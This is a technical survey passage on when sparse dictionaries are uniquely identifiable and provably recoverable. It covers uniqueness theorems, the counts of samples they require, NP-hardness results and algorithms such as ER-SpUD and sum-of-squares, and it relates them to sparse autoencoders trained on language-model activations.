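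The last condition is a non-degeneracy assumption, and Cohen and Gillis object that it basically assumes uniqueness. Their objection is fair, since a rival dictionary would need the kind of accidental subspace that the condition forbids. But the assumption is mild in practice, because Hillar and Sommer prove that such subspaces occur with probability zero when the coefficients are independent draws from a continuous distribution.

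Another restriction is harder to accept. As Hillar and Sommer point out, the theorem compares the true dictionary only with dictionaries that also satisfy the spark condition and whose codes also have exactly k active atoms and fill every support. A learning algorithm does not guarantee these properties, and checking the spark of a learned dictionary is NP-hard.

### A theorem with almost no conditions on the rival

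Hillar and Sommer remove these restrictions. Their theorem gives a fixed list of N = k·C(m,k)² k-sparse codes zᵢ such that, for every dictionary D satisfying the spark condition, the samples xᵢ = Dzᵢ have an essentially unique sparse coding. The alternative dictionary D′ may be any matrix with m columns that reproduces the samples with k-sparse codes.

With one active atom per sample, the proof is short and needs only m samples, one for each atom, so that xᵢ = dᵢ. If D′ also reproduces them with one active atom each, then

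dᵢ = cᵢ d′π(i),

where π(i) is the index of the rival atom active in sample i. No cᵢ can be zero, because the spark condition rules out a zero atom. Now suppose that samples i and j used the same rival atom. Then dᵢ and dⱼ would be parallel, which the spark condition also rules out. The m true atoms therefore correspond to m different rival atoms, which is all of them, so D′ is D with its atoms reordered and rescaled. If we undo those changes in the rival codes, we get k-sparse codes for the same samples in D, and by the spark condition these must be the original codes.

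For larger k, the list has k·C(m,k) codes for each support. Their coefficient vectors are in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. Hillar and Sommer choose distinct non-zero numbers α and use the coefficients α, α², …, αᵏ. For k = 2, these could be (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, no two of which are parallel.

There are k·C(m,k) samples with a given support S. The rival dictionary has only C(m,k) supports of size k, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of these samples share a rival support S′. These k samples are linearly independent, so they span the k-dimensional subspace of the atoms in S. They also lie in the span of the k rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are the same.

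Each support in the true dictionary has a partner support in the rival dictionary with the same span. A combinatorial lemma turns this matching of spans into a matching of atoms. Under the spark condition, the spans of two supports intersect exactly in the span of the atoms they share. If two supports share k − 1 atoms, their spans therefore intersect in a (k − 1)-dimensional subspace, and the partner supports determine the same subspace in the rival dictionary. Each repetition of this step lowers the dimension by one, until there is one line for each atom and the argument for k = 1 applies.

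Suppose k = 2, the true dictionary has atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃, and an alternative dictionary has atoms d′₁, d′₂ and d′₃. Suppose also that the plane of d₁ and d₂ is the plane of d′₂ and d′₃, and the plane of d₁ and d₃ is the plane of d′₁ and d′₂. These two planes meet in a line that contains both d₁ and d′₂, so d₁ and d′₂ are parallel.

The bound k·C(m,k)² contains a square because one list of codes has to work for every dictionary. If we fix the dictionary first and then draw random coefficients, k + 1 samples per support are enough with probability one, or (k + 1)·C(m,k) in total. The proof uses the fact that, with probability one, k + 1 samples fit into k dimensions only if they all have the same true support. Each support in a competing dictionary can therefore hold at most k + 1 samples. Since there are as many of these supports as true ones, each must hold exactly k + 1 samples to account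 for all the data, and those samples must all come from one true support.

If the supports are random too, some will take much longer than others to appear k + 1 times. Hillar and Sommer give (k + 1)·C(m,k)/β as the number of samples needed for a failure probability of β. However, they treat all ways of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, which isn't true of independent draws. By the standard coupon-collector argument, even seeing every support once takes about C(m,k)·log C(m,k) draws.

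### Fewer supports

Not every combination of atoms needs to occur. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, use a smaller collection of supports with the "singleton intersection property", which means that for each atom, the supports containing it have only that atom in common. The "poodle" and "dog" example violates this. They also require every atom to belong to the same number r of supports, and each support to have more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) samples in general position. By the pigeonhole principle, that is just enough to guarantee that k of those samples share a support in any competing dictionary.

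We can construct such a collection by arranging the atoms in a circle and taking every run of k neighbours. This gives m supports, with r = k, and m(k − 1)·C(m,k) + m samples in total. If k is the square root of m, we can instead arrange the atoms in a square and use its rows and columns, since each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. For 4,096 atoms and k = 64, this takes only 128 supports.

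The full spark condition is no longer necessary either. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with k = 2 and six atoms in five dimensions, where e₁ to e₅ are the coordinate directions and the sixth atom is v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The spark condition fails because v − e₁ = e₃ + e₅, so the supports {v, e₁} and {e₃, e₅} can produce the same vector. But if the data uses only neighbouring pairs in the circle e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅, v, the support {e₃, e₅} never occurs, and the samples still determine all six atoms. A dictionary can therefore be unique even if it allows ambiguous codes for vectors outside the dataset. The theorem still requires any two atoms to be linearly independent, so no two can be exactly parallel or opposite.

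Under these conditions on the supports, the result holds for almost every choice of dictionary and coefficients, as long as d is at least 2k. We can also use it to certify a learned solution without knowing the true one, because if a dictionary and its codes satisfy the conditions, no essentially different solution exists. Checking some of the conditions takes exponential time in general.

### Noise, surplus atoms and average sparsity

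Garfinkle and Hillar also allow errors. If the true and rival reconstructions of every sample differ by at most ε, and ε is below a threshold, then after reordering and rescaling, every rival atom lies within C₁ε of the corresponding true atom. C₁ depends on the dictionary, the supports and the coefficients. The errors in the codes are also roughly proportional to ε. For k = 1, C₁ is 1 divided by the smallest coefficient, so an atom that occurs only weakly is harder to locate.

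The threshold is unavoidable. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular and of length one, with one sample for each atom, and we replace the first two atoms with a zero vector and their average, ½(d₁ + d₂). The average reconstructs each of the first two samples with an error of about 0.71, and the other samples are still reconstructed exactly. If we tolerate an error that large, a dictionary that merges two features is as acceptable as the true one.

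For larger k, the constant C₁ depends on the angles between the subspaces of different supports, and it grows without limit as those subspaces become harder to separate. In *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, Garfinkle (2020) simulated small random dictionaries with the square arrangement of supports and found that the factor that depends on these angles varied less as the dictionaries grew. He conjectures that this holds in general. Nobody has shown that the constant is small for a trained dictionary with thousands of atoms, so the theorem establishes stability but not how much error an SAE could tolerate.

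The theorem also covers a rival with more atoms than the true dictionary, which is relevant because SAE researchers choose m without knowing the true number. A rival with fewer than m atoms cannot fit the samples within the tolerance. One with m′ atoms, where m′(r − 1) < mr, must contain at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms, up to noise, provided each support has more than (k − 1)·C(m′,k) samples. For the square arrangement, where r = 2, a hundred surplus atoms can cost us at most a hundred of the 4,096 true ones. For the circular arrangement with k = 40, they can cost 3,900. If m′ is more than twice m, the theorem guarantees nothing for any arrangement with k above 1.

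Many methods limit the average number of active atoms instead of setting a maximum for each sample. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the guarantee to the dictionary that minimises this average, but this requires more samples per support. Since the true codes have at most k active atoms, the minimising dictionary's codes can't average more than k. Any of its codes with more than k active atoms must therefore be offset by others with fewer than k, and the proof limits how many samples can have codes that small. This leaves enough codes with at most k active atoms for the earlier argument to apply.

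This result concerns the number of active atoms, whereas SAEs with an L1 penalty minimise the sum of the coefficients. Garfinkle proves the corresponding statement for L1 only for k = 1, with no noise and atoms of length one. In that case, the absolute coefficients in any code sum to at least the length of the sample, with equality only if all the active atoms are parallel to it. For larger k, the example of atoms that always occur together shows that an L1 statement needs some condition on the coefficients as well as on the supports.

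### Independent atoms and a counterexample

All these bounds for k above 1 contain the enormous factor C(m,k). Cohen and Gillis show that this factor disappears when the dictionary's r atoms are linearly independent, which means the dictionary can't be overcomplete.

The r atoms define r different hyperplanes of dimension r − 1, each spanned by all the atoms but one. A sample with at most k active atoms lies in at least r − k of these hyperplanes, one for each inactive atom. Assume that any r − 1 of the samples in one true hyperplane are linearly independent. If a rival dictionary lacks this hyperplane, each of its own r hyperplanes can contain at most r − 2 of those samples, because r − 1 would span the true hyperplane. Each sample must also lie in at least r − k of the rival's hyperplanes, so the true hyperplane can contain at most r(r − 2)/(r − k) samples. If it contains more, the rival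 dictionary must include it. Once the rival includes all the true hyperplanes, their intersections give the atoms.

If every hyperplane has this many well-spread samples, the dictionary is unique. One sample can count towards several hyperplanes, so the total is of order r³/(r − k)². For 768 independent atoms and k = 40, the smallest dataset that could meet the condition has about 850 samples. The bound (k + 1)·C(m,k) would require nearly 5 × 10⁶⁸ samples.

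The same counting exposed an error in an earlier result. In 2005, Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki published a theorem that r samples in each hyperplane suffice when each sample has exactly r − 1 active atoms. For r = 3, that means three samples in each of three planes. Cohen and Gillis found nine samples that meet this condition and have two different decompositions. Their construction takes the three planes of one dictionary and the three planes of another, which cross in nine lines, and places one sample on each line. Here is an instance with whole numbers:

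(1, −1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (3, −1, 0),
(1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −1), (3, 0, −1),
(0, 1, −1), (0, 3, −2), (0, 2, −3).

Every sample has two non-zero entries, so the coordinate directions give each sample a code with two active atoms. The atoms (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (5, −1, −1) also give each sample a code with two active atoms. For example, (2, −1, 0) is one third of (1, −2, 1) plus one third of (5, −1, −1).

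Samples with random coefficients would almost never line up like this, so the counterexample matters mainly for guarantees that must hold in every case. For k = r − 1, Cohen and Gillis build ambiguous datasets with r³ − 2r² samples, so a worst-case guarantee needs on the order of r³ samples.

Uniqueness depends on how the samples are divided among the planes as well as on how many there are. Nine samples divided 3, 3 and 3 can be ambiguous, but nine divided 4, 3 and 2 are not, provided the samples counted for each plane lie outside the planes already identified and no two of them are parallel. The plane with four samples must belong to any valid dictionary. Once that plane is identified, three samples are enough to identify the next one and two to identify the last.

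With non-negative coefficients, even fewer samples are needed, and three per plane are always enough in the three-atom case. If we draw the atoms as the corners of a triangle, samples with at most two active atoms lie on its edges. A straight line can't meet those edges in three places unless it runs along one of them. Cohen and Gillis leave the extension to higher dimensions open.

They also leave the overcomplete case open. With more atoms than dimensions, the number of hyperplanes is combinatorial, because every set of d − 1 atoms can span one. But a proof wouldn't need to identify them all. For four atoms in three dimensions, with two active at a time, four well-chosen planes out of the six determine every atom. This suggests that much smaller bounds may exist for overcomplete dictionaries, but it doesn't prove one.

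### The counts at the size of an SAE

For m = 4,096 and k = 40, C(m,k) is about 3 × 10⁹⁶. Training an SAE of this size uses about 5 × 10⁸ tokens, and each token supplies one activation.

| Sufficient condition | Number of samples | For m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of codes for every dictionary (Hillar and Sommer) | k·C(m,k)² | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Only m different supports, with noise (Garfinkle and Hillar) | m(k − 1)·C(m,k) + m | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
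| k + 1 random samples for every support (Hillar and Sommer) | (k + 1)·C(m,k) | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |

No training run will come near these numbers. If supports were uniformly random, almost certainly no two of the 5 × 10⁸ activations would share one, but even the smallest count in the table requires 41 samples for every support.

All the numbers in the table are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They are so large mainly because the pigeonhole argument allows the rival dictionary to use all C(m,k) supports. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a practical number of samples suffices if the rival, too, uses only a modest number of supports. If both dictionaries are limited to 4,096 different supports, the same argument needs 39 × 4,096 + 1 samples per support, or about 6.5 × 10⁸ in total, which is close to the size of a real training run. Language-model activations are unlikely to use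 so few supports, but the calculation shows how much of the requirement comes from allowing the rival dictionary to use all of them.

If supports were uniformly random, each atom would be active in about 4.9 million of the training run's activations and each pair of atoms in about 46,500, so the run would contain many examples of one atom without the other. However, a real feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only about 50 times in the run.

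Hillar and Sommer also describe earlier experiments in which a random matrix compressed small patches of natural photographs to half their dimensions before dictionary learning. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the localised striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs, so the codes had survived the compression. They say such experiments suggest that learning can succeed with less data than their bounds require when the compression is moderate.

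Garfinkle also calculated how often the pigeonhole step would succeed with fewer samples, and found that it would almost always succeed with a small fraction of the deterministic count. The calculation assumes that all ways of dividing the samples among a rival dictionary's supports are equally likely. A uniqueness theorem has to exclude every rival, including one with an unusual division, so these probabilities give a reason to look for better bounds but don't prove any. Garfinkle lists the necessary number of samples and the necessary structure of the supports as open problems.

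### What statistical analyses require

Other papers study how well a dictionary can be estimated from N samples when the codes follow a random model. The resulting sample counts are powers of m and d, with no binomial coefficient.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, study the same L1-penalised cost as the older SAE design, but with the best code for each sample instead of an encoder's output. They assume that each support is chosen uniformly at random and that the active coefficients are uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent. They prove that with on the order of d·m³ samples, the cost has a local minimum close to the true dictionary with high probability. Without noise, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how close the minimum should be, but with noise, halving the distance appears to require about four times as many. The result still holds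 with some outliers (samples unrelated to the dictionary) if their total energy is small enough.

A local minimum is a dictionary that no small change can improve. The theorem therefore shows that the true dictionary is a stable place for training to end up, but it doesn't rule out other minima far away, some of which might have a lower objective value. This guarantee is weaker than the uniqueness Hillar and Sommer prove, but it requires far fewer samples.

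For d = 768 and m = 4,096, d·m³ is about 5 × 10¹³, before an unspecified constant. That is 100,000 times the size of the training run. The theorem also has conditions that an SAE of this shape can't meet. One is that the cumulative coherence, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and any k others, must be at most 1/4. By the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, no dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions satisfies this for k above 7. Another condition, which compares the spread of the coefficients with the overlap of the atoms, fails even at k = 1 with the published constants. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that some of these restrictions come from their use of coherence, and suggest a proof based on the restricted isometry property might allow much larger k.

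Their model also requires the signs of any two active coefficients to be uncorrelated, so that positive and negative values balance out. In an SAE with non-negative codes, every active coefficient is positive, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if the supports were uniformly random.

Lower bounds show how far the number of samples could fall for any method at all. Jung, Eldar and Görtz study the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible method on the dictionary that is hardest for it. In *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014), they derive a lower bound that scales as m²/N when the number of active atoms stays constant. They extend this in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (2015), where the risk for sufficiently incoherent dictionaries is at least

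c·m²/(SNR·N),

with c a constant and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio. To make the error vanish, N must therefore grow at least in proportion to m² and in inverse proportion to the SNR. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the bound holds for every method.

With 4,096 atoms, m² is about 1.7 × 10⁷, so a run of 5 × 10⁸ tokens is about 30 times as large. Whether that is enough depends on c and on the noise. If the part of an activation that no sparse sum captures acts like noise with a tenth of the signal's energy, the SNR is 10 and the margin grows to a factor of about 300. If that noise has 30 times the signal's energy, the margin disappears.

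## Algorithms that provably recover a dictionary

Even when the samples determine a single dictionary, an algorithm still has to find it. One could follow the uniqueness proofs and search for groups of k + 1 samples that lie in a k-dimensional subspace, but there are far too many groups to check. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) note in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* that the earliest procedure with a proof of correctness needs exponentially many samples and exponential running time. Later algorithms are much faster, but their proofs assume random codes with few enough active atoms.

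### Equal optima and worst-case hardness

Let X be the d × N matrix with the samples as columns and Z the m × N matrix of their codes, so that X = DZ. Learning a dictionary usually means minimising a cost such as ‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ over D and Z together, with atoms of length at most one. If we fix either matrix, the cost is convex in the other, so every local minimum is global. The cost isn't jointly convex in D and Z, because it contains their product.

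Reordering a dictionary's m atoms doesn't change the cost, so every optimum has m! equally good versions. Recovering any one of them would be enough, but averaging two of them can lose the individual atoms. For example, the average of (d₁, d₂) and (d₂, d₁) is two copies of ½(d₁ + d₂). A convex cost is no higher at this average than at the two optima, so no convex cost that ignores the order of the atoms can single out the true dictionary, even up to reordering.

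Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary that represents given samples as sparsely as possible is NP-hard. Approximating the best sparsity to within even a large factor is also hard. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, separately proved NP-hardness by reduction from the problem of splitting a network into two groups with the densest possible links between them.

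In practice, people use alternating minimisation, which repeatedly improves the codes with the dictionary fixed, then the dictionary with the codes fixed. K-SVD is a popular version. To update an atom, it takes the samples that currently use the atom, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what remains (the top singular vector). Razaviyayn and colleagues point out that K-SVD is not guaranteed to reach even a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. They propose a scheme that is guaranteed to reach one, but a stationary point can still be far from the true dictionary.

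### Square dictionaries: sparse rows

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm proven to recover a dictionary. The algorithm, ER-SpUD, requires a square, invertible dictionary (m = d) and no noise. It also assumes that each entry of Z is non-zero with probability k/d, independently of the others, so a sample has k active atoms on average. The non-zero values are assumed to be random and symmetric around zero.

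The algorithm works with the rows of Z instead of its columns. Row j lists the coefficients of atom j across all the samples. Since D is invertible, the rows of X and Z span the same space, so every row of Z equals wᵀX for some vector w.

For example, take the atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) and five samples with these codes:

row 1 of Z: (2, 0, 3, 0, 1)
row 2 of Z: (0, 1, 0, 2, 1)

The rows of X are then (2, 1, 3, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 3, −2, 0). Adding a times row 1 of Z to b times row 2 gives (2a, b, 3a, 2b, a + b). If a and b are both non-zero, this vector has at least four non-zero entries. Each row of Z has three, so the rows of Z are the sparsest vectors in the space. Spielman and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability once N is of order d log d.

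To avoid a combinatorial search for the sparsest vector, the algorithm minimises the L1 norm ‖wᵀX‖₁. The constraint rᵀw = 1, where r is one of the samples, rules out w = 0 and makes the problem a linear programme. If r is the fifth sample in the example, with code (1, 1), the constraint becomes a + b = 1 and the L1 norm is 5|a| + 3|b| + 1. The minimum is at a = 0 and b = 1, which gives row 2 of Z. If r is the first sample, with code (2, 0), the solution gives half of row 1.

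When the rows have similar L1 norms, the programme tends to return the row of the atom with the largest coefficient in r, because that row can meet the constraint with the smallest weight. This fails if all the coefficients in r have the same size. A better choice for r is the sum of two samples, since an atom active in both can have about twice the coefficient of the others. The full algorithm has four steps:

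1. Pair the samples at random and add each pair to get a vector r.
2. Solve the linear programme for each r and keep the resulting vector wᵀX.
3. Pick the sparsest of these vectors one at a time, skipping any that is a combination of those already picked, until there are d of them. These are the rows of Z, up to order and scale.
4. Solve X = DZ for D.

ER-SpUD exactly recovers D and Z with high probability when N is at least on the order of d² log² d and k is at most a constant times √d. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) show that slightly modified versions need only on the order of d log d samples. For d = 768, this reduces the number of samples from about 26 million to about 5,100, ignoring constant factors.

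Spielman and colleagues also compared methods on simulated data with 10 to 60 dimensions and 1 to 10 active atoms. A variant of ER-SpUD solved almost every case, except those with 10 dimensions and at least 6 active atoms. K-SVD, using the best of five random starts in each trial, sometimes got stuck in local optima even when the codes were quite sparse.

### Why ER-SpUD stops near √d

The limit on k comes from a rival solution to the linear programme. Suppose every non-zero coefficient is 1 or −1, and r is the sum of two samples that share one atom, with the same sign in both. The shared atom then has a coefficient of size 2 in r, and the other 2k − 2 active atoms have coefficients of 1 or −1. The correct solution puts a weight of size ½ on the shared atom's row, while the rival puts a weight of size 1/(2k) on the row of every atom active in r, each with the same sign as that atom's coefficient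 in r.

The correct solution has an L1 norm of about kN/(2d), which grows with k. When k is large, a typical sample contains several of the rival's atoms at once, and their random signs partly cancel, so the rival's norm levels off at a multiple of N/√d. In 768 dimensions, the expected norms are:

| Active atoms, k | Correct row | Rival mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.013N | 0.017N |
| 29 | 0.019N | 0.019N |
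| 40 | 0.026N | 0.020N |

The rival becomes equally good at k ≈ 29, close to √768 ≈ 27.7. Spielman and colleagues prove that the single-sample version fails with high probability when k exceeds a constant times √(d log d), and say that similar limits apply to the version with pairs.

Sun and colleagues get past this limit by changing the constraint. They transform the data so that the dictionary becomes nearly orthogonal, then minimise a smooth version of ‖qᵀX‖₁ over vectors q of length one. Each row in an equal mixture of 40 now has a weight of 1/√40, which is much larger than 1/40. With 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions and coefficients of 1 or −1, a single row has a norm of about 0.05N and the mixture about 0.17N, so the minimisation favours the single row.

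Unit vectors form a sphere, which isn't convex, so local minima could be a problem. Sun and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian coefficients and enough samples, every local minimum lies close to a solution that reproduces a row of Z, and some direction leads downhill from every saddle point. An algorithm that uses curvature can therefore start anywhere. The guarantee holds when k is any fixed fraction of d below one third, which means up to about 255 active atoms in 768 dimensions. They give the required number of samples only as polynomial in d and other quantities.

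They also fitted orthogonal dictionaries to 8 × 8 patches of real photographs, with 100 random starts per photograph. The final objective values for each photograph differed by less than one part in a thousand. This suggests that the starting point mattered little, though even equal values wouldn't prove that the dictionaries were the same.

### Overcomplete dictionaries: decode and update

None of this works directly when m exceeds d, because the rows of X then span at most d dimensions, too few to contain all m rows of Z. The algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries instead start with a rough guess and improve it by alternating minimisation.

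Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analyse a version of alternating minimisation close to common practice. Each round finds the codes by L1 minimisation, sets small coefficients to zero, fits the dictionary by least squares and rescales the atoms to length one. Finding the codes relies on the restricted isometry property. If the initial atoms are accurate enough, the error bound at least halves in every round, and all rounds can use the same m² log m samples (up to a constant).

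In a simulation with 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, three active atoms per sample and about 8,000 samples, the initialisation left an error of 0.56, where 1 means that at least one atom is perpendicular to its match. A few rounds of alternating minimisation reduced the error to about 10⁻⁶. The theorem does not cover problems of this size. Its proof requires 25,050·k³/√d to be below ½, even for the best-spread dictionaries, so k = 1 already needs more than 2.5 billion dimensions.

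Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, use a much cheaper decoding step. They compute the inner product of the sample with every atom and set the small ones to zero, which resembles the one-pass encoder of an SAE. Then they update each atom by

dᵢ ← dᵢ + η · average of (x − Dz)·sign(zᵢ),

where η is the step size and sign(zᵢ) is 1, −1 or 0.

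To see why this works, suppose the true atom is (0.96, 0.28), the current guess is (1, 0), and no other atoms are active. The sample (1.92, 0.56) gets the coefficient 1.92, leaving an error of (0, 0.56). The opposite sample gets −1.92 and leaves (0, −0.56), but multiplying by the coefficient's sign turns this into (0, 0.56). Both samples therefore move the guess towards the true atom. Other active atoms also contribute to the error, but their signs are random relative to the sign of zᵢ, so their contributions mostly average out.

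The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is of order √(k/d), and a more careful update makes the remaining error negligible. The basic version needs mk samples per round, up to logarithmic factors, or about 160,000 for m = 4,096 atoms and k = 40 if those factors are ignored.

The averaging relies on coefficients of both signs, whereas many SAEs have only non-negative ones. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) suggests subtracting one sample from another. The difference, D(z − z′), has up to 2k active atoms, and each of its coefficients is as likely to be positive as negative. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the theorem in Arora and colleagues (2015) requires the coefficients to be independent. Two features that tend to occur together will usually both come from z or both from z′, so their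 coefficients in the difference will tend to have the same sign.

### Finding a starting dictionary from pairs of samples

The rough guess also has to come from the data. Arora and colleagues (2015) choose two samples, u and v, and hope that they share exactly one atom. If k = 40 and all supports are equally likely, about a quarter of random pairs do. The algorithm then computes the matrix

M = average of ⟨x, u⟩⟨x, v⟩ xxᵀ

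over fresh samples x. If x contains the shared atom dᵢ, both inner products include a term proportional to zᵢ, so their product includes zᵢ², which is always positive, times a factor that depends only on u and v. These samples therefore reinforce each other in the average. Interference from other atoms is smaller and has random signs. As a result, M is close to a multiple of dᵢdᵢᵀ, and its top singular vector is close to dᵢ.

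If the largest singular value of M is big and the second is much smaller, the algorithm keeps the vector unless it already has a similar one. It discards the other pairs and repeats until it has m atoms. The method also works when m is unknown, as it is for neural networks.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an earlier algorithm that also starts with pairs of samples. It links two samples if their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value, which indicates that they share an atom. But the atom shared by samples u and v may differ from the one shared by v and w. The algorithm checks this by counting the samples linked to all three, since there are many more of them when u, v and w have an atom in common. This test lets it collect all the samples that contain a given atom. It can then estimate the atom by averaging these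 samples with consistent signs, or by taking their top singular vector. The second method resembles the K-SVD update, except that K-SVD assigns samples to atoms using its current dictionary, which may be wrong.

√d appears again because of the inner product test. When all non-zero coefficients are 1 or −1, a shared atom contributes 1 or −1 to the inner product of two samples. The rest of the inner product is a sum of about k² overlaps between different atoms. In a random dictionary, each overlap is typically about 1/√d in size and has a random sign, so the sum is typically about k/√d in size. In 768 dimensions, this is 0.36 for k = 10 active atoms and 1.44 for k = 40, which is larger than a shared atom's contribution. If the signs weren't random, the overlaps could add up to k²/√d, and the guarantee would hold only for k up to about the fourth root of d, which is 5.3 for d = 768.

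The update step is less restrictive. Arora and colleagues (2015) prove that it makes progress for k up to d, ignoring logarithmic factors, if decoding finds the correct supports and signs. They prove that thresholding finds them for k up to order d/log d when the supports are uniformly random. The proofs therefore depend mainly on finding a good starting point, but Arora and colleagues also report that alternating minimisation doesn't seem to work much beyond √d in practice.

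### Higher moments

Barak and colleagues get past the barrier for overcomplete dictionaries by studying how the average of ⟨x, u⟩ᵖ varies with the direction u, for an even power p. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and u makes an angle φ with the first. For p = 2, the relevant sum is cos²φ + sin²φ, which is 1 in every direction and so can't be used to locate the atoms. For p = 4, the sum cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ is 1 at the atoms and ½ halfway between them. Higher powers make these peaks easier to separate from interference when many atoms are active.

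Interference can still create other local peaks, so climbing from a random direction may fail. Instead of searching for peaks, the sum-of-squares method solves a sequence of larger and larger convex problems. It runs in polynomial time if the fraction of active atoms is at most d^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, and in time d^O(log d) if the fraction is a small constant. It doesn't require low coherence, but it recovers the atoms only approximately. Barak and colleagues write that exact recovery isn't possible under their weak assumptions, and that the algorithm is efficient only asymptotically.

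### The guarantees compared

In this table, μ is the coherence, c is a constant that differs between rows, and the sample counts omit constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Codes | Permitted k | Samples | Running time | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-SpUD (Spielman and colleagues) | Square, invertible | Independent entries, symmetric values | c√d | d² (d in modified versions) | Polynomial; N/2 linear programmes | Exact |
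| Optimisation over the sphere (Sun and colleagues) | Square, invertible | Independent entries, Gaussian values | Below d/3 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exact |
| L1 decoding and least squares (Agarwal and colleagues) | Overcomplete, RIP; low coherence for the start | Uniform supports, independent bounded values | c·d^(1/6) from a good start; about d^(1/9) with one way of finding it | m² | Polynomial; one L1 problem per sample and round | Exact in the limit |
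| Overlapping clusters (Arora and colleagues (2013)) | Overcomplete, low coherence | Nearly independent supports, values of both signs bounded away from zero | c/(μ log d), and below about √m | m²/k² + mk² for k up to m^(2/5) | N²d | Exact in the limit |
| Thresholding and sign update (Arora and colleagues (2015)) | m of order d, low coherence | As above, with pairwise conditions | c/(μ log d) | mk per round | mdN per round, md²N for the start | To within √(k/d), or a negligible error with more samples |
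| Sum of squares (Barak and colleagues) | m of order d, coherence unrestricted | Weakly dependent, odd moments zero | A small constant fraction of m | Polynomial | Polynomial or d^O(log d) | Approximate |

For d = 768, √d is about 28, below the 40 active atoms in our running example. The constants are unknown, so 28 is not a sharp cut-off, but in both numerical examples the difficulty appears near this size. The bounds that depend on coherence allow even fewer active atoms. Ignoring the constant, 1/(μ log d) is about 4.6 for a dictionary at the Welch bound and 0.8 for a random one.

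Only optimisation over the sphere and sum of squares, the last two methods to pass √d, could allow k = 40. But the first can't recover 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, and the second is impractical. The algorithms need much less data than the uniqueness theorems. Even m² log m samples is only about 1.4 × 10⁸ for 4,096 atoms, and a training run has 5 × 10⁸ activations. But the algorithms assume that the supports and coefficients are random in specific ways.

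### Local identifiability

Some papers prove a weaker result, that the true dictionary is a local optimum of a sensible objective. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Gribonval and Schnass proved this for square dictionaries without noise, where the objective is to minimise the L1 norm of Z over all exact factorisations with unit-length atoms. Geng, Wang and Wright extended the result to overcomplete dictionaries with low coherence and k up to order √d. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach studied the same question for noisy data.

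*Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) goes further with a different objective. It looks for the dictionary that maximises the sum, over all samples, of each sample's k largest absolute inner products with the atoms. If the coefficients have equal absolute values and random signs, the true dictionary is exactly a local maximum for k below 1/(2μ). In our running example, that allows 15 active atoms at the Welch bound and 2 in a random dictionary. For k up to order 1/μ², a local maximum still lies close to the true dictionary.

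The local result can extend beyond the spark limit. In the dictionaries of Fickus and colleagues, the spark is only 1 + 1/μ, so some codes with slightly more than 1/(2μ) active atoms are ambiguous. In large dictionaries of this kind, 1/μ² is far larger than 1/(2μ). The local result can still hold because it concerns averages over random samples, to which the ambiguous codes contribute little.

The choice of k matters, however. Suppose three perpendicular atoms generate the data, and each sample has two active atoms with coefficients of ±1/√2. If the objective counts only the largest inner product, the true dictionary scores 0.707 on every sample. Tilting the third atom slightly towards the first raises the score of samples that contain both with the same sign, while every other sample still scores at least 0.707 with one of the unchanged atoms. The tilted dictionary therefore has a higher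 total, so the true one isn't a local maximum.

Schnass showed that, for k = 1, the objective used by K-SVD can identify a dictionary to arbitrary precision only if the dictionary is tight, meaning that the squared inner products of its atoms with a unit vector have the same sum for every unit vector. She conjectures that the same is true for larger k.

The true dictionary being a local optimum helps only if training starts close enough to it. Agarwal and colleagues require every initial atom to be within 1/(2592k²) of the true one, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 40. Arora and colleagues (2015) allow a distance of order 1/log d, which is about 0.15 in 768 dimensions before multiplying by a small constant. With 4,096 random atoms, the closest to a given true atom is typically about 1.3 away. In practice, people usually start with random atoms or samples from the data. Arora and colleagues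 (2015) write that these choices often work but that they don't know how to analyse them.

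## What a one-pass encoder can recover

Most algorithms that recover a dictionary compute each code carefully. An SAE uses a single affine map followed by ReLU or TopK, which can fail to find the code even when the dictionary is known and the code is unique.

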